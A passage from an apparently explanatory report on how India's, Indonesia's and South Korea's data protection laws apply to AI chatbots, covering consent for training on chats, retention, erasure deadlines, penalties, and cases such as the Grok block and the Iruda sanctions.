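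The company also has no obvious legal ground for generating the statement. Read literally, the law creates the same problem for true statements, whenever a chatbot tells its users something about a person that the exclusion does not cover. In Brazil, a company can at least invoke legitimate interests for an ordinary answer about a doctor's career, but in India it would need the doctor's consent.

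## India: consent, stored conversations and a board without members

In India, a developer will usually have to ask its own users for consent, which it has no way to do with strangers on the web. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* has neither a contract basis nor a general legitimate interests basis for processing personal data, and its exclusion for public data does not cover what people type into a private chat. The *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025), from India's IT ministry (MeitY), set out the details. Most of the Act and the Rules takes effect only in May 2027, so no chatbot company has to meet these duties yet.

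### Notice and consent

A company that asks for consent must give a notice that people can understand without reading anything else, so a paragraph in a long privacy policy is not enough. Under rule 3, the notice must itemise the personal data, state the purposes of the processing and specifically describe the service or use. It must also link to a page where people can withdraw consent, exercise their other rights or complain to the Data Protection Board of India, which enforces the Act. Users can ask for the notice in English or any of the 22 languages listed in the Constitution.

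It is hard for a chatbot company to itemise the data it collects, because it cannot know whether a user will type a recipe or a diagnosis. It can list the kinds of data it stores, such as messages, files and voice recordings, but a phrase like "anything you type" hardly itemises what the messages contain. The Rules set no minimum level of detail. A cautious company would probably mention health information.

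Consent must be "free, specific, informed, unconditional and unambiguous", and the user must give it by a clear affirmative action. Consent covers only the data necessary for the stated purpose. Withdrawing it must be about as easy as giving it. In a dispute, the company must prove that it gave notice and that the user agreed.

### Can a company train on chats without asking?

Section 7(a) lets a company use data that a person has voluntarily provided for a specified purpose, unless the person has indicated that they do not consent. In one of the Act's examples, a woman messages an estate agent for help finding a flat, and the agent may use her details to look for one but must stop once she no longer wants help. Somebody who pastes a hospital letter into a chatbot and asks what it means is in much the same position, so the company can answer without a formal request for consent.

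A company might try to stretch section 7(a) to cover training. The Act defines a specified purpose as the purpose mentioned in the company's notice, so if the notice mentions training and the user keeps typing without objecting, the company could claim that the section applies. That would create an opt-out system much like the one American developers already use.

The argument probably fails because the user must have provided the data *for* that purpose, and someone who pastes in a letter does so to have it explained. Accepting the argument would also leave little room for the consent rules in section 6, since companies would have no reason to ask for consent if a line in a notice were enough.

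A company that wants to train on chats therefore most likely needs consent for the training itself. A setting that is already on when the user opens an account doesn't count as consent, because the user has taken no action. American developers that train on chats by default would have to change that setting for users in India.

It is less clear whether one "I agree" button could cover both the service and training. In another of the Act's examples, a telemedicine app asks for consent to process a user's data and to access her phone contacts. She agrees to both, but her consent counts only for the telemedicine service, because the service does not need her contacts. A chatbot company could argue that it had listed training as a second purpose, while the app had listed no separate purpose for the contacts.

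The Act also does not say clearly whether a company may turn away users who refuse consent to training. Its requirement that consent be "unconditional" suggests that it may not. But section 6(5) makes people bear the consequences of withdrawing consent, and its example is an online shop that stops taking a customer's orders. The shop, however, needs her data to deliver her orders, while a chatbot can answer a question without training on it. The safest design is a separate switch for training that is off by default and does not affect the service.

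Users also type in other people's data. A woman who asks about her brother's diabetes cannot consent for him, and section 7(a) covers only data that people provide about themselves. Outside a medical emergency, the company has no obvious legal ground even for answering her. It could argue that it is processing the data on her behalf, and that the Act doesn't apply to what individuals do for personal purposes. This is a plausible defence of answering her, but not of training on the data, which the company does for its own purposes.

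The Act is more lenient about older chats. If a user consented before the Act took effect, the company must send a notice as soon as is reasonably practicable, but it may keep using the data until the user withdraws consent. The Act does not specify whether the earlier consent has to meet the new standard, so companies will probably argue that an old default setting was enough.

### A year of compulsory storage

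Two rules require companies to keep data. Rule 6, on security, requires a company to log access to personal data and keep both the logs and the data for a year, so that it can detect and investigate unauthorised access. Such logs would help establish who saw what after a fault like the one in 2023 that showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's conversations.

Rule 8(3) requires a company to keep all personal data it processes, along with the associated traffic data and other logs of the processing, for at least a year. The company must then erase them, unless another law or a government notification requires it to keep them longer. According to Bar and Bench, the draft rules contained only the security requirement, and this general duty first appeared in the final version.

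The general duty serves the state's purposes, which the Rules list as national security, functions and disclosures under Indian law, and deciding which companies to designate as large controllers. IAPP likewise says the duty is mainly meant to help companies respond to requests from state agencies. Under rule 23, the government can demand information from a company for the same purposes. It can also forbid the company to tell the user about the demand if doing so is likely to harm India's sovereignty or security.

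It is unclear whether companies must keep the text of conversations as well as records about them. The Rules give the example of an e-book shop, which must keep order details, personal data and logs for a year even if the customer deletes her account. With a chatbot, most of the personal data are in the conversation, so a literal reading covers both prompts and answers. ThePrint reads the rule this broadly, as covering all personal data even after a user withdraws consent. In *Recommendations Regarding Rule 8(3) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025*, the compliance company Aparajitha asked for several ambiguities to be clarified.

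It is ambiguous when the year begins. The Act counts storage as processing, so a company that stores a chat is processing it every day, and on a literal reading the year would never end. In the e-book example, the year runs from the date of the transaction, which makes more sense.

The one-year minimum applies to all controllers, as Mondaq explains. A separate rule requires very large online shops, gaming services and social networks to erase data after three years of inactivity, but it doesn't mention chatbots. Read literally, the minimum would prevent a chatbot company from offering people in India a private mode that stores nothing. Anthropic's 30-day retention limit for users who have opted out of training would also be too short.

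The duty to keep data for a year extends to processors. An airline that puts a developer's chatbot on its site must make sure that the developer also keeps the passengers' data for that long. If the airline had asked the developer to keep nothing, it would have to change the contract.

### Deleting the hospital letter

Suppose the resident pastes in the hospital letter on 1 June 2027 and asks the company to delete it on 1 September. Section 12 gives the resident a right to erasure, because the Act treats data provided under section 7(a) as given with consent. But the company may keep data if a law requires it to, and rule 8(3) appears to require it to keep the letter for at least a year. The company would therefore have to keep the letter until at least 1 June 2028 and then erase it. If it had also trained on the letter in August 2027, the year for the training copy would arguably run until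 August 2028.

Once the resident withdraws consent, the company must stop processing the letter within a reasonable time, except where the law requires or authorises it to continue. Rule 8(3) requires storage only for the state's purposes, so the company should remove the letter from its training sets and ordinary systems and restrict access to it. The resident must still wait for the letter to be deleted, and until then hackers could steal it and officials could demand it.

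The Indian Rules give the company up to 90 days to respond to a grievance and set no separate deadline for deletion, whereas the GDPR normally gives it a month.

Someone could challenge rule 8(3) in court. Section 40 allows only rules that are consistent with the Act, and section 8(7) requires companies to erase data once consent or the purpose has ended. The government would reply that section 8(7) exempts retention under "any law for the time being in force". It probably has the better argument on the wording. A court might still ask whether storing everybody's chats for a year is a proportionate limit on the constitutional right to privacy.

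If the company has already trained a model on the letter, withdrawing consent does not make that training unlawful, provided the resident had agreed to it. The company must still erase the personal data it holds, and the Act has no exception for "technical limits" like the one in Brazil's law. It is uncertain whether the duty to erase extends to the model, because, as in Europe, that depends on whether the weights contain personal data.

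### False answers about users

Unlike the doctor, the resident can also demand a correction under section 12. If the chatbot stores a note that the resident has diabetes, although the hospital letter ruled it out, the company must correct the note on request. The resident's request may contain only "verifiably authentic" information, but the letter should be enough. Unlike the GDPR, the Indian law also penalises people who file false or frivolous complaints, by up to ₹10,000.

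The accuracy duty in section 8(3), which is the doctor's best argument, also applies to data the company is likely to disclose to another controller. For example, a chatbot that books a medical appointment may pass the resident's details to a clinic.

Section 8(3) requires the company under Indian law to "ensure" that personal data is accurate, whereas the GDPR requires only every reasonable step towards accuracy. All language models make mistakes, so none can meet the Indian standard literally. The Board may decide to expect only what is reasonable, but section 8(3) contains no such limit.

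### Users under 18

The Act treats everyone under 18 as a child, and a company must obtain a parent's verifiable consent before it processes any of a child's personal data. A 17-year-old who wants a chatbot's help with homework will need a parent's permission. Brazil requires parental consent only for children under 12, and the GDPR lets member states set the age for online services between 13 and 16.

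Under Rule 10, the company must confirm that the parent is an identifiable adult, using reliable details that it already holds, identity details that the parent provides, or a digital token from an authorised body. The Rules give much less detail on how to recognise a child. In their examples, either the child admits to being a child or the parent opens the account. The duty in the Act applies whatever the child says, so a company that relies on a typed date of birth is taking a risk. It may, however, process data without parental consent to confirm that a user is not a child.

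The Act bars companies from tracking children, monitoring their behaviour or targeting advertising at them, even if a parent agrees. It does not define behavioural monitoring, so the ban might cover a chatbot that remembers a pupil's mistakes and adjusts its lessons, or one that checks for signs of self-harm. Schools may track pupils for educational activities, and services may do so to keep harmful material away from children, but neither exemption clearly covers a general chatbot's memory. The Act also bans processing that is likely to harm a child's well-being, and no exemption lifts that ban.

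The government can lower the age limit for a particular company if it is satisfied that the company handles children's data in a "verifiably safe" way. Chatbot companies with many teenage users have a reason to apply.

### Extra duties for large controllers

The government can designate a company as a "significant data fiduciary" based on factors such as the amount and sensitivity of the data it processes or the risk it poses to elections or national security. *MeitY Plans To Cut Short DPDP Compliance Timeline* (2026), by the law firm S.S. Rana & Co., suggests that companies operating AI systems could be designated.

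A designated company must appoint a data protection officer based in India and an independent auditor. Every year, it must carry out an impact assessment and an audit and have the main findings sent to the Board. It must also check that its technical measures, including "algorithmic software", are unlikely to put people's rights at risk. This check is the closest the Rules come to regulating AI models, and for a chatbot it could mean testing whether the model reproduces users' letters.

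Storing data in India may be the most expensive duty. The government can specify personal data that designated companies must not send out of the country. For other companies, the Act allows transfers abroad unless the government restricts them. A chatbot company without servers in India could therefore keep operating from abroad until the government designated it and specified the kind of data its users enter.

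### The timetable

The Act's definitions and the sections that set up the Board took effect on 13 November 2025. The provisions on registering consent managers followed a year later. The main duties, including notice, consent, retention and parental consent, are due to take effect on 13 May 2027. DSCI's *Insight Brief on DPDP Rules* gives the same date.

On 22 January 2026, MeitY met Meta, Google, Apple and other technology companies to discuss shorter deadlines, according to the Takshashila Institution (2026). Under a proposal in an email quoted by Storyboard18, companies would have had 12 months instead of 18, which would have moved the deadline to November 2026. The one-year retention duty would have started within 90 days of the amendment, according to S.S. Rana & Co.

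The government does not appear to have adopted the proposal. In September, Business Standard's *SBI aims for DPDP compliance by December, ahead of May 2027 deadline* (2026) reported that the country's largest lender was still preparing for the later date, May 2027. In November, Free Press Journal's *India's DPDP Rules Put Ransomware Attacks Under The Scanner* still gave that date as the start of companies' main duties. The government's 2026 order on children's consent and data audits, which India Briefing covered in October, therefore does not seem to have changed the date.

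Section 43A of the Information Technology Act 2000 remains in force until May 2027. It requires companies to pay compensation if their negligent security exposes sensitive personal data and someone suffers a loss as a result. It does not give residents a general right to have a chat deleted.

Consent managers are the only part of the system that started recently. A consent manager is a company that runs a platform where people can give, review and withdraw consent to different controllers. It must not be able to read the data passing through its platform, and must keep a record of each person's consents for at least seven years. If chatbot companies joined such a platform, users could opt out of training by all of them in one place.

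The government has launched a portal where Indian companies with a net worth of at least ₹20 million can apply to become consent managers, according to IANS's *Personal data protection* (2026). They apply to the Board, so Verma (2026) asked in *DPDP Dilemma* whether the Board was as ready as the applicants.

### A board with nobody on it

MeitY invited applications for the Data Protection Board's chairperson and four members on 6 May 2026. The government had appointed none of them by 14 November, according to an official cited in Hindustan Times' *Six months on, Data Protection Board of India still without chairperson, members* (2026). There was still no sign of an appointment by early December.

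Courts have nevertheless been referring people to the Board in a growing number of cases (Chaudhary, 2026, *India's Data Protection Board*). These people cannot get a hearing. Even a full board could not yet help them, because its powers to investigate their complaints and impose penalties start only in May 2027. For now, the Act would let it investigate only consent managers that breach the conditions of their registration.

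Section 39, in force since November 2025, makes the gap worse by barring civil courts from hearing matters "for which the Board is empowered". A claimant could argue that the bar does not yet apply, because the Board has no power over these complaints before May 2027. An ordinary statute also cannot remove the High Courts' constitutional power to protect fundamental rights.

After May 2027, the resident will first have to complain to the company, which can take up to 90 days to respond. The Board will then have six months to complete an inquiry, which it can extend by three months at a time. The Board can act only on a complaint, a report of a data breach, a referral from the government or a court's direction, whereas the ANPD's inspectors opened a general investigation of Grok on their own initiative. Only the government can make rules, so the question of training on chats may remain open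 until somebody complains.

### Penalties

The Act sets a maximum penalty for each kind of breach. Indian law states the amounts in crore, and one crore is ten million.

| Breach | Maximum penalty | Example for a chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Poor security | ₹250 crore | Leaving stored chats open to hackers |
| Failing to report a data breach | ₹200 crore | Not telling users about a leak of their chats |
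| Breaking the rules on children | ₹200 crore | Accepting a 15-year-old without a parent's consent |
| Breaking the duties of a designated company | ₹150 crore | Skipping the yearly audit |
| Most other breaches | ₹50 crore | Training on chats without consent |

The highest penalty is less than $30 million. Unlike the GDPR's maximum, it does not rise with a company's turnover, although the government can double the amounts without going through Parliament. The maximum penalty for unlawful training would be a fifth of that for poor security, a small sum for a company that spends billions on its models.

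The Board can impose a penalty only if the breach is "significant", and the money goes to the government. The Act gives victims no compensation, and it will repeal section 43A when the main duties begin. The GDPR, by contrast, gives people a right to compensation from the company.

Once the Board has penalised a company at least twice, it can advise the government to block public access to the company's service in India. For a foreign company whose chatbot has many Indian users but which has no office in India, blocking is probably a more serious threat than the fine, which it might refuse to pay.

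### How independent the Board would be

The Act requires the Board to function as an independent body, and PIB, the government's press office, describes it as one. Siddiqui (2026) argues in *Is India's Data Protection Board Independent Enough To Protect You?* that passing a law is not enough to make a regulator independent.

The government has a great deal of control over the Board. It sets the number of members and appoints them for renewable two-year terms. Three of the five people on the committee that recommends a chairperson are senior civil servants, and the government chooses the other two. The Board also needs government approval to appoint staff, most of whom would be on loan from public bodies. The ANPD's directors, by contrast, have four-year terms and need the Senate's approval.

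The government cannot cut board members' pay after appointing them, and it can remove them only on listed grounds and after a hearing. Companies and complainants can appeal the board's decisions to a tribunal. But a member who wants a second term still has a reason not to annoy the government.

This is less of a problem in a dispute between the resident and a foreign chatbot company, where the government may have no stake. It is a bigger problem if the resident complains that officials misused the hospital letter after getting it from the archive the company must keep. The Board might not be able to consider that complaint, because section 17 lets the government exempt state bodies from the Act on grounds such as national security and public order.

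## Indonesia: a broad law without its regulator

Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Law, Law 27 of 2022, took effect in October 2022 and gave companies two years to comply with most of it. The whole law has applied since October 2024, but the President has not yet created the agency that should enforce it. India has founded its data protection board, although the board has no members yet.

The detailed rules also came late. President Prabowo Subianto signed the 225-article Government Regulation 33 of 2026 on 16 July. It circulated publicly only in late August, according to The Star's *New rules likely to unlock cross-border data flows* (2026). From 16 January 2027, companies risk sanctions for breaching the regulation, according to Assegaf Hamzah & Partners' *PDP Law Updates* (2026). In December 2026, a chatbot company had to obey the law but still had a few weeks to prepare for the regulation.

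### Whom and what the law covers

Article 2 extends the law to acts abroad that have legal consequences in Indonesia or for Indonesian citizens in other countries. Future of Privacy Forum's *Indonesia's Personal Data Protection Bill* notes that this covers more processing than data protection laws typically do. For example, the law may apply if a Canadian developer copies the forum posts of an Indonesian nurse who works in Taiwan. The GDPR does not cover EU citizens abroad on the basis of citizenship alone.

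The main limit is the vague phrase "legal consequences". According to PPC Land, the regulation's explanatory memorandum describes the aim as protecting Indonesians abroad who suffer loss when somebody processes their data outside the country. On that view, having the nurse's posts in a training set may not be enough, but a false answer that makes her lose a job probably would be. The company in the invented example is an easier case because it offers its chatbot to people in Indonesia.

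Unlike India's law, Indonesia's has no general exclusion for publicly available data. The 2026 regulation expressly includes data from the public domain in its test for whether a combination of data identifies someone. A developer therefore needs a legal basis to copy web pages about people, whoever published them.

The law calls sensitive data "specific" data. This includes health, biometric and genetic data, criminal records, children's data and personal financial data. The GDPR's special categories include neither of the last two, but they do include religion, which Indonesian law classes as general data. A mother who asks a chatbot about her son's school marks and a man who pastes in a bank statement are both entering specific data, but a user who mentions going to church is not.

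This label matters less than it would in Europe or Brazil. According to Chambers' *Data Protection & Privacy 2026* (2026), the law has no separate regime for specific data, so a company can choose from the same legal bases as for any other data. In principle, it could claim a legitimate interest in training on the resident's hospital letter, a claim that Brazil's law rules out. It would probably still fail the balancing test, because the resident only wanted the diagnosis explained.

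### Legal bases and notice

The law's six legal bases for processing personal data match the GDPR's: consent, contract, legal obligation, vital interests, public tasks and legitimate interests. A chatbot company can rely on its contract with users to process their data when answering their questions. To train a model on personal data, it needs consent or legitimate interests.

A company that relies on legitimate interests must assess its purpose, whether the processing is necessary, and how its interests weigh against people's rights. It must also document how it reduces the risks. Assegaf Hamzah & Partners report that the official explanation gives security monitoring, health and safety, and crime prevention as examples. These are only illustrative, but none resembles training a commercial chatbot. Developers in Europe have more to rely on, because the EDPB uses a conversational assistant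 as an example.

Consent must be explicit, free and specific. From January 2027, consent that a company bundles with its terms and conditions will count as ambiguous, and therefore invalid. A setting that allows training by default would be unlikely to qualify as consent either. The regulation also prohibits companies from giving worse service to people who refuse consent, unless the service needs the data. That rule appears in an article on offers of goods and services, so a company might argue that it doesn't apply to training. If it does apply, companies can't give worse service to people who refuse training unless the service needs their data. India's law leaves open whether they can.

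The 2022 law requires a parent's or guardian's consent to process children's data but sets no age limit for who counts as a child. The regulation sets the limit at 18, as in India.

The notice rule may be the hardest for developers that crawl the web. A company that obtains personal data from someone other than the data subject must inform the data subject within 30 working days, and the law firm Assegaf Hamzah & Partners includes public sources among its examples of indirect collection. Taken literally, the rule would require a developer that copied a clinic's web page to notify the doctor named on it, along with everyone else whose data is on the pages it crawled. The regulation does not appear to have the GDPR's exception for disproportionate effort. A prominent public notice might be enough, but the agency would have to decide that.

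### Assessments, automated decisions and transfers

A company must assess the impact of potentially high-risk processing before it begins. The law lists seven kinds of high-risk processing, and a general chatbot involves at least three: large-scale processing, processing of specific data and the use of new technology. The regulation's explanatory memorandum lists AI and machine learning as new technologies, so a developer can hardly argue that it is exempt. The assessment must describe the processing, justify it as necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. The company must review the assessment whenever the risk changes, for example when a new model can search the web for people.

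Under the GDPR, a company must consult the authority if a high risk remains despite its safeguards. The Indonesian regulation allows consultation but doesn't require it, and there is currently no authority to consult.

People can also object to decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, if the decisions have legal or significant effects on them. PPC Land gives examples from the explanatory memorandum: refusing credit or a job, setting prices from personal data, and aiming advertising at vulnerable groups in ways that strongly affect them. An employer that lets a language model reject applicants would have to offer a human decision or another route to any rejected applicant who successfully objects. The GDPR prohibits such decisions, with exceptions, so applicants under it do not have to object first. Neither rule helps the doctor much, because the chatbot gave a patient false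 information but the patient decided to go elsewhere.

The rules on transfers abroad matter to any company without servers in Indonesia. The law allows a transfer if the destination protects personal data at least as well as Indonesia does. Otherwise the sender needs binding safeguards, such as a contract, or, failing that, the person's consent. Chambers describes a transfer as a controller or processor giving somebody outside Indonesia access to data. A resident who types into a foreign chatbot for private purposes is neither a controller nor a processor, so typing alone is arguably not a transfer. An Indonesian airline that sends passengers' questions to a foreign developer is clearly transferring data.

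The airline will find the regulation difficult to use. The agency must still list the countries with adequate data protection, write the standard contract clauses, and approve the internal rules that corporate groups use. Consent works only for occasional transfers that involve few people, so the airline cannot rely on it for a customer service chatbot. Until the agency exists, the airline's best option is probably its own contract with strong safeguards.

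A 2024 regulation also requires hospitals, clinics and digital health platforms to store health data in Indonesia and get the health minister's approval before sending them abroad. The regulation probably doesn't cover a general chatbot that a patient pastes a letter into, but it would be a serious obstacle for a hospital that wanted to put the same chatbot on its website.

### What a company can do in 72 hours

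Indonesian law gives a company "three times twenty-four hours" for several kinds of request, while the GDPR allows a month, or up to three months for a complex request. The deadlines below follow PPC Land's account of the regulation.

| Request | What the company must do within 72 hours |
|---|---|
| Correct or update data | Make the correction |
| See the data | Give access |
| Get a copy | Confirm the request and state how long the copy will take |
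| Withdraw consent | Stop the processing |
| Suspend or restrict processing | Do so, or refuse with grounds |
| Erase data | Notify the person about the erasure |

The 72 hours in the last row apply to the notice, which may come before or after the erasure depending on the reason for erasing the data. The law seems to set no deadline for the erasure. But somebody who asks a company to delete a letter usually also means to withdraw any consent to its use, and the company must stop processing the letter within 72 hours of that withdrawal. Since the law counts storage as processing, the company arguably has to delete the letter within the same 72 hours. A more sensible reading is that it must stop using the letter at once and delete it soon afterwards.

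The company must also check who is asking. In the view of Assegaf Hamzah & Partners, it usually has to do this within the 72 hours, and a new 72 hours begins after the check only for requests for copies. Weekends count because the deadline is in hours. If the resident writes at six on Friday evening, the company has until six on Monday evening.

The conversation log is manageable. The request comes from the resident's account, so a login may be enough proof of identity. The company can find the conversation through the account, hide it from staff and other systems, and delete it from the main database the same evening. It should also look for copies elsewhere, such as in error reports and samples for human reviewers. Deleting it from backups takes longer, because companies often overwrite them only on a fixed schedule. Until then, the company can record that it must not restore this conversation.

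Removing the letter from the training set is harder, and how hard depends on how the company built the set. If each conversation still has an internal number linking it to the account, an engineer can find and remove the letter in a few hours. If the company removed those numbers to protect privacy, it has to search for the text itself and may need to ask the resident for some of the wording. It must then search every filtered or reformatted version of the dataset. A well-prepared company could do all this by Monday, but a company doing it for the first time would probably take longer.

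If a training run is under way and the model has not reached the letter yet, the company can skip it. If the model has already learned from the letter, the company can go back to an earlier saved version of the weights and continue from there, losing the work done since. That is realistic over a weekend if the saved version is a few days old.

No company can retrain a large model in three days. It can add a filter that blocks the resident's details, or put an older model back into service. It could also try unlearning, but that would not prove that the letter was gone. Whether the law requires more depends on whether weights are personal data, which no Indonesian authority has settled. The law's definition covers data that identify a person indirectly or in combination with other information, so the agency could adopt the EDPB's view. But if it did, and applied the 72-hour deadline literally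 to weights, companies could not comply. The right to restrict processing offers a better solution, because the law provides for *proportionate* restriction, and a good filter might qualify.

This timetable assumes that the company had consent to train on the letter. If it relied on legitimate interests, the resident has no consent to withdraw and would have to request restriction or deletion instead. The company might also claim that training is scientific research, for which the law suspends several of these rights, but that claim seems weak for a commercial chatbot.

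The doctor is in a stronger position than the resident, at least in the text of the law. The false claim about a suspension is inaccurate personal data, and the company has 72 hours to correct it. A filter is the only remedy it could have ready in time. The doctor may have no account, so the company also needs a quick way to check that the request is genuine.

### Could a false answer be a crime?

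The Indonesian law makes it a crime to unlawfully collect, disclose or use other people's personal data, or to create false personal data. The GDPR has no prison terms and leaves criminal penalties to the member states.

The false-data offence seems to fit chatbots closely. It applies to anyone who intentionally creates false personal data or falsifies personal data to benefit themselves or somebody else, in a way that may cause loss to others. The maximum prison term is six years.

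The harm element is easy to meet in the doctor's case, because the law requires only that the falsehood *may* cause loss, and patients may well avoid a doctor they think was suspended for malpractice. The sentence is also false information about an identifiable person. The wording of the offence is not limited to forgery, such as inventing an identity to get a loan, though a defence lawyer could argue that forgery is its target.

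The main obstacle is intent, because nobody at the company decided to say anything about the doctor. Indonesian courts do sometimes treat knowingly accepting a risk as intent, so a prosecutor could argue that the company knows its model produces false claims and sells it anyway. But the offence also requires an aim to benefit. The company wants to earn money from its chatbot, and it would earn at least as much if the answer were true, so it is hard to say that it created the false claim in order to profit.

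If the company ignores the doctor's complaint and the chatbot repeats the claim to other patients, the prosecutor's case is stronger, since the company can no longer say it was unaware of the falsehood. Even then, a conviction seems unlikely, because the offence is about people who fabricate data for gain, and carelessness or saving money on filters fits that description poorly.

A user could commit the offence much more easily. If a rival clinic asked the chatbot to write a convincing notice of the doctor's suspension and sent it to patients, the clinic would have created false data deliberately and for its own benefit. The company would be more a witness than a suspect, unless it knew what the clinic was doing.

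The collection offence may be a greater risk for developers, because a crawler copies pages on purpose and for commercial gain. The prosecutor would still have to show that the collection was unlawful and link it to a loss. Copying a page that a clinic published for patients is unlikely to harm the doctor, but copying a leaked patient list could harm the patients.

The criminal fines are now small. The 2022 law set a maximum of 6 billion rupiah for falsifying data, but Chambers reports that a 2026 law on criminal penalties cut this to 500 million, or roughly $30,000. It also cut the maximum for the other offences to 200 million. Courts can fine a company up to ten times these amounts. The prison terms did not change, so employees face more serious penalties than the company does.

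The criminal provisions applied from the start, without the two-year transition, and people have gone to prison under them. The first judgment came from the Karanganyar District Court on 16 March 2023, in case 5/Pid.Sus/2023/PN Krg. The court convicted the defendant of falsifying data and imposed four years in prison and a fine of 1 billion rupiah. Several convictions have followed. Prosecutors do not appear to have used the law against an AI developer.

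### Fines without an agency

The administrative penalties could be much larger. The agency will be able to issue a warning, temporarily suspend processing, order the deletion of data or fine a company up to 2% of its annual revenue, half the GDPR's maximum percentage. Unlike Brazil's limit, the provision quoted in *Langgar UU PDP, Perusahaan Bisa Kena Denda hingga 2 Persen Pendapatan* (Untari, 2026) does not restrict the revenue to one country or cap the fine at a fixed sum. If the agency counted worldwide revenue, a company that takes in $10 billion a year could be fined $200 million. The agency must consider factors such as the harm, the number of people affected and the company's cooperation, and it may set the fine at zero.

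The regulation sets short deadlines. The agency has three working days to check a complaint, up to 74 to investigate it and 30 to decide on a sanction. That is about five months in total, compared with the more than five years Brazil's ANPD took to fine ByteDance.

None of this can happen yet. As of March 2026, the law's own authority did not exist, so it had imposed no administrative penalties, according to Chambers. The government has been working on the presidential regulation to create it since late 2022. It published a draft in late February 2026, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Regional Round-Up* (2026), and in August officials still expected to need about two more months. On 4 November, a ministry official said the final draft was with the President, according to Harian Jogja's *Kemkomdigi Siapkan Satgas Jelang Pembentukan Badan Pengawas Data Pribadi* (2026). By early December, there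 was no sign that the President had signed it.

The delay affects not only penalties but also the further rules that the agency is supposed to write on matters such as impact assessments, transfers and checking parents' consent. The regulation refers to such rules 30 times. Until the agency issues them, companies may process data as long as they comply with the regulation itself. A developer could follow every article and still not know whether its public notice or transfer contract was good enough.

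For now, a directorate general in the Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs acts as the data protection authority, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026). It can investigate under older rules on electronic systems, but the law gives the power to impose the 2% fine to the agency. *Kasus 5,7 Juta Data Pelanggan Fore Bocor, Komdigi Siapkan Sanksi* (Untari, 2026) reports that in November the ministry was examining a suspected leak of 5.7 million customer accounts at the coffee chain Fore and preparing sanctions in case it found a breach of the law. The case may show how far the ministry thinks it can act without the agency.

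The doctor and the resident could complain to the ministry or sue. The law gives people a right to compensation, and courts can order a company to correct data or stop processing it. Winning a lawsuit would take far longer than 72 hours, and a company with no office or assets in Indonesia might ignore the judgment.

### The block on Grok

The ministry can still put pressure on foreign companies by blocking their services. On 10 January 2026, it temporarily blocked access to Grok throughout Indonesia because of the chatbot's sexualised images. The communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called such images a serious violation of human rights and dignity, and the ministry summoned X to explain. Brazil's authorities sent X their recommendation on the same issue ten days after the block.

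The ministry relied for this on Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, not the data protection law. The regulation governs private companies that run online services, and Article 9 requires them to make sure their systems do not contain or spread prohibited content. According to Chambers, these rules let the ministry block a service if it facilitates prohibited content, or if its operator has not registered with the ministry or refuses to give the authorities access to its systems or data. Officials did not have to ask whether a generated picture was personal data or what legal basis X had for making it.

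The ministry conditionally restored access to Grok on 1 February, after X sent a letter describing measures against misuse. The ministry said it would keep checking whether the measures worked and could block Grok again if it found further violations. X got its service back in about three weeks, largely on its own assurances. Ten days later, Brazil's authorities rejected the same kind of evidence as insufficient.

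The data protection law could have supported a case against X. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the law's official explanation gives facial images as an example of biometric data, so an Indonesian agency might have had less trouble than the ANPD in treating the photographs as specific data. X would also have needed a legal basis for altering them, and should have assessed the impact before launching the tool. But the law's administrative sanctions do not include blocking a website, and there was no agency to impose the sanctions it does include.

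Blocking Grok worked much faster than a data protection case would have, but it also cut off everyone who used it for something harmless. A block would be a strange response to one false sentence about a doctor, even if the ministry could classify that sentence as prohibited content. The threat of a block is still the best reason for a foreign chatbot company to answer the ministry's letters, but it gives the company much less reason to remove the resident's hospital letter from its training set by Monday evening.

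## South Korea: penalties and orders against chatbot companies

Unlike Indonesia, South Korea has a working data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC). It sanctioned a chatbot company in April 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. The PIPC enforces the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA), whose legal bases, like the GDPR's, include consent, contract and legitimate interests.

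The PIPC can fine a company, impose a penalty, order it to correct something, or only recommend the correction. News reports often confuse these measures. Fines are for minor breaches and are capped at an amount set by law. Penalties are for serious breaches and are capped at a percentage of the company's revenue (Chambers, *Data Protection & Privacy 2026*, South Korea chapter).

### Iruda and the private messages

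Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up, ran two apps, Science of Love and Text@, that analysed private chats people submitted from the messaging service KakaoTalk. It then used these chats to build Iruda, a chatbot that spoke as a young woman. The chats contained 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users, according to *South Korean AI chatbot developer fined for illegally collecting personal data* (Lee, 2021).

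Iruda soon became notorious for offensive remarks about minorities, and then for its origins. Cho reports in *Apology from 'Iruda' Developer After 5 Days of Controversy* that Scatter Lab also admitted it had not properly protected personal data in development records it shared on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code.

The PIPC found eight breaches of the PIPA. The central one concerned purpose limitation. People had shared their chats to learn about their relationships, and Scatter Lab went beyond the stated purposes by using the messages to train a chatbot without asking for consent.

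The company had to pay a penalty of 55.5 million won and fines of 47.8 million won, a total of 103.3 million won (about $93,000), according to a Yonhap report quoted by Dissent (2021). Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes this as the first time the PIPC had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminately processing personal data.

Scatter Lab first offered to delete data only for users who asked. Days later, in January 2021, it announced that it would voluntarily discard Iruda's whole database and the trained model once the investigations were over, as Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*. It would still delete data in the original apps only on request. The PIPC issued its decision three months later, so the case does not show whether the commission would have ordered the company to destroy the model.

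### A small fine for OpenAI

The March 2023 fault in ChatGPT exposed conversation titles, as well as some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their card numbers. It lasted nine hours and affected 687 users in South Korea, according to The Korea Times' *ChatGPT fined $2,829 for exposing personal info of 687 Korean users*.

In July the PIPC fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, or roughly four dollars for each affected user. According to Digital Policy Alert, the fine was for reporting a leak of users' personal information to the Korean authorities after the 24-hour deadline. The PIPC did not blame the leak on negligent security, according to Asia Economy's *User Personal Information Leak*, but it did recommend improvements.

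Italy's much larger fine, since annulled, also covered the legal basis for OpenAI's training, which the PIPC left alone.

### Six language model companies under inspection

The PIPC began examining training in November 2023, with a preliminary inspection of six companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and the Korean firms Naver and Wrtn. It uses preliminary inspections to look for weaknesses before there has been a complaint or a leak. It ended this one on 27 March 2024, recommending improvements to all six companies and imposing no penalties.

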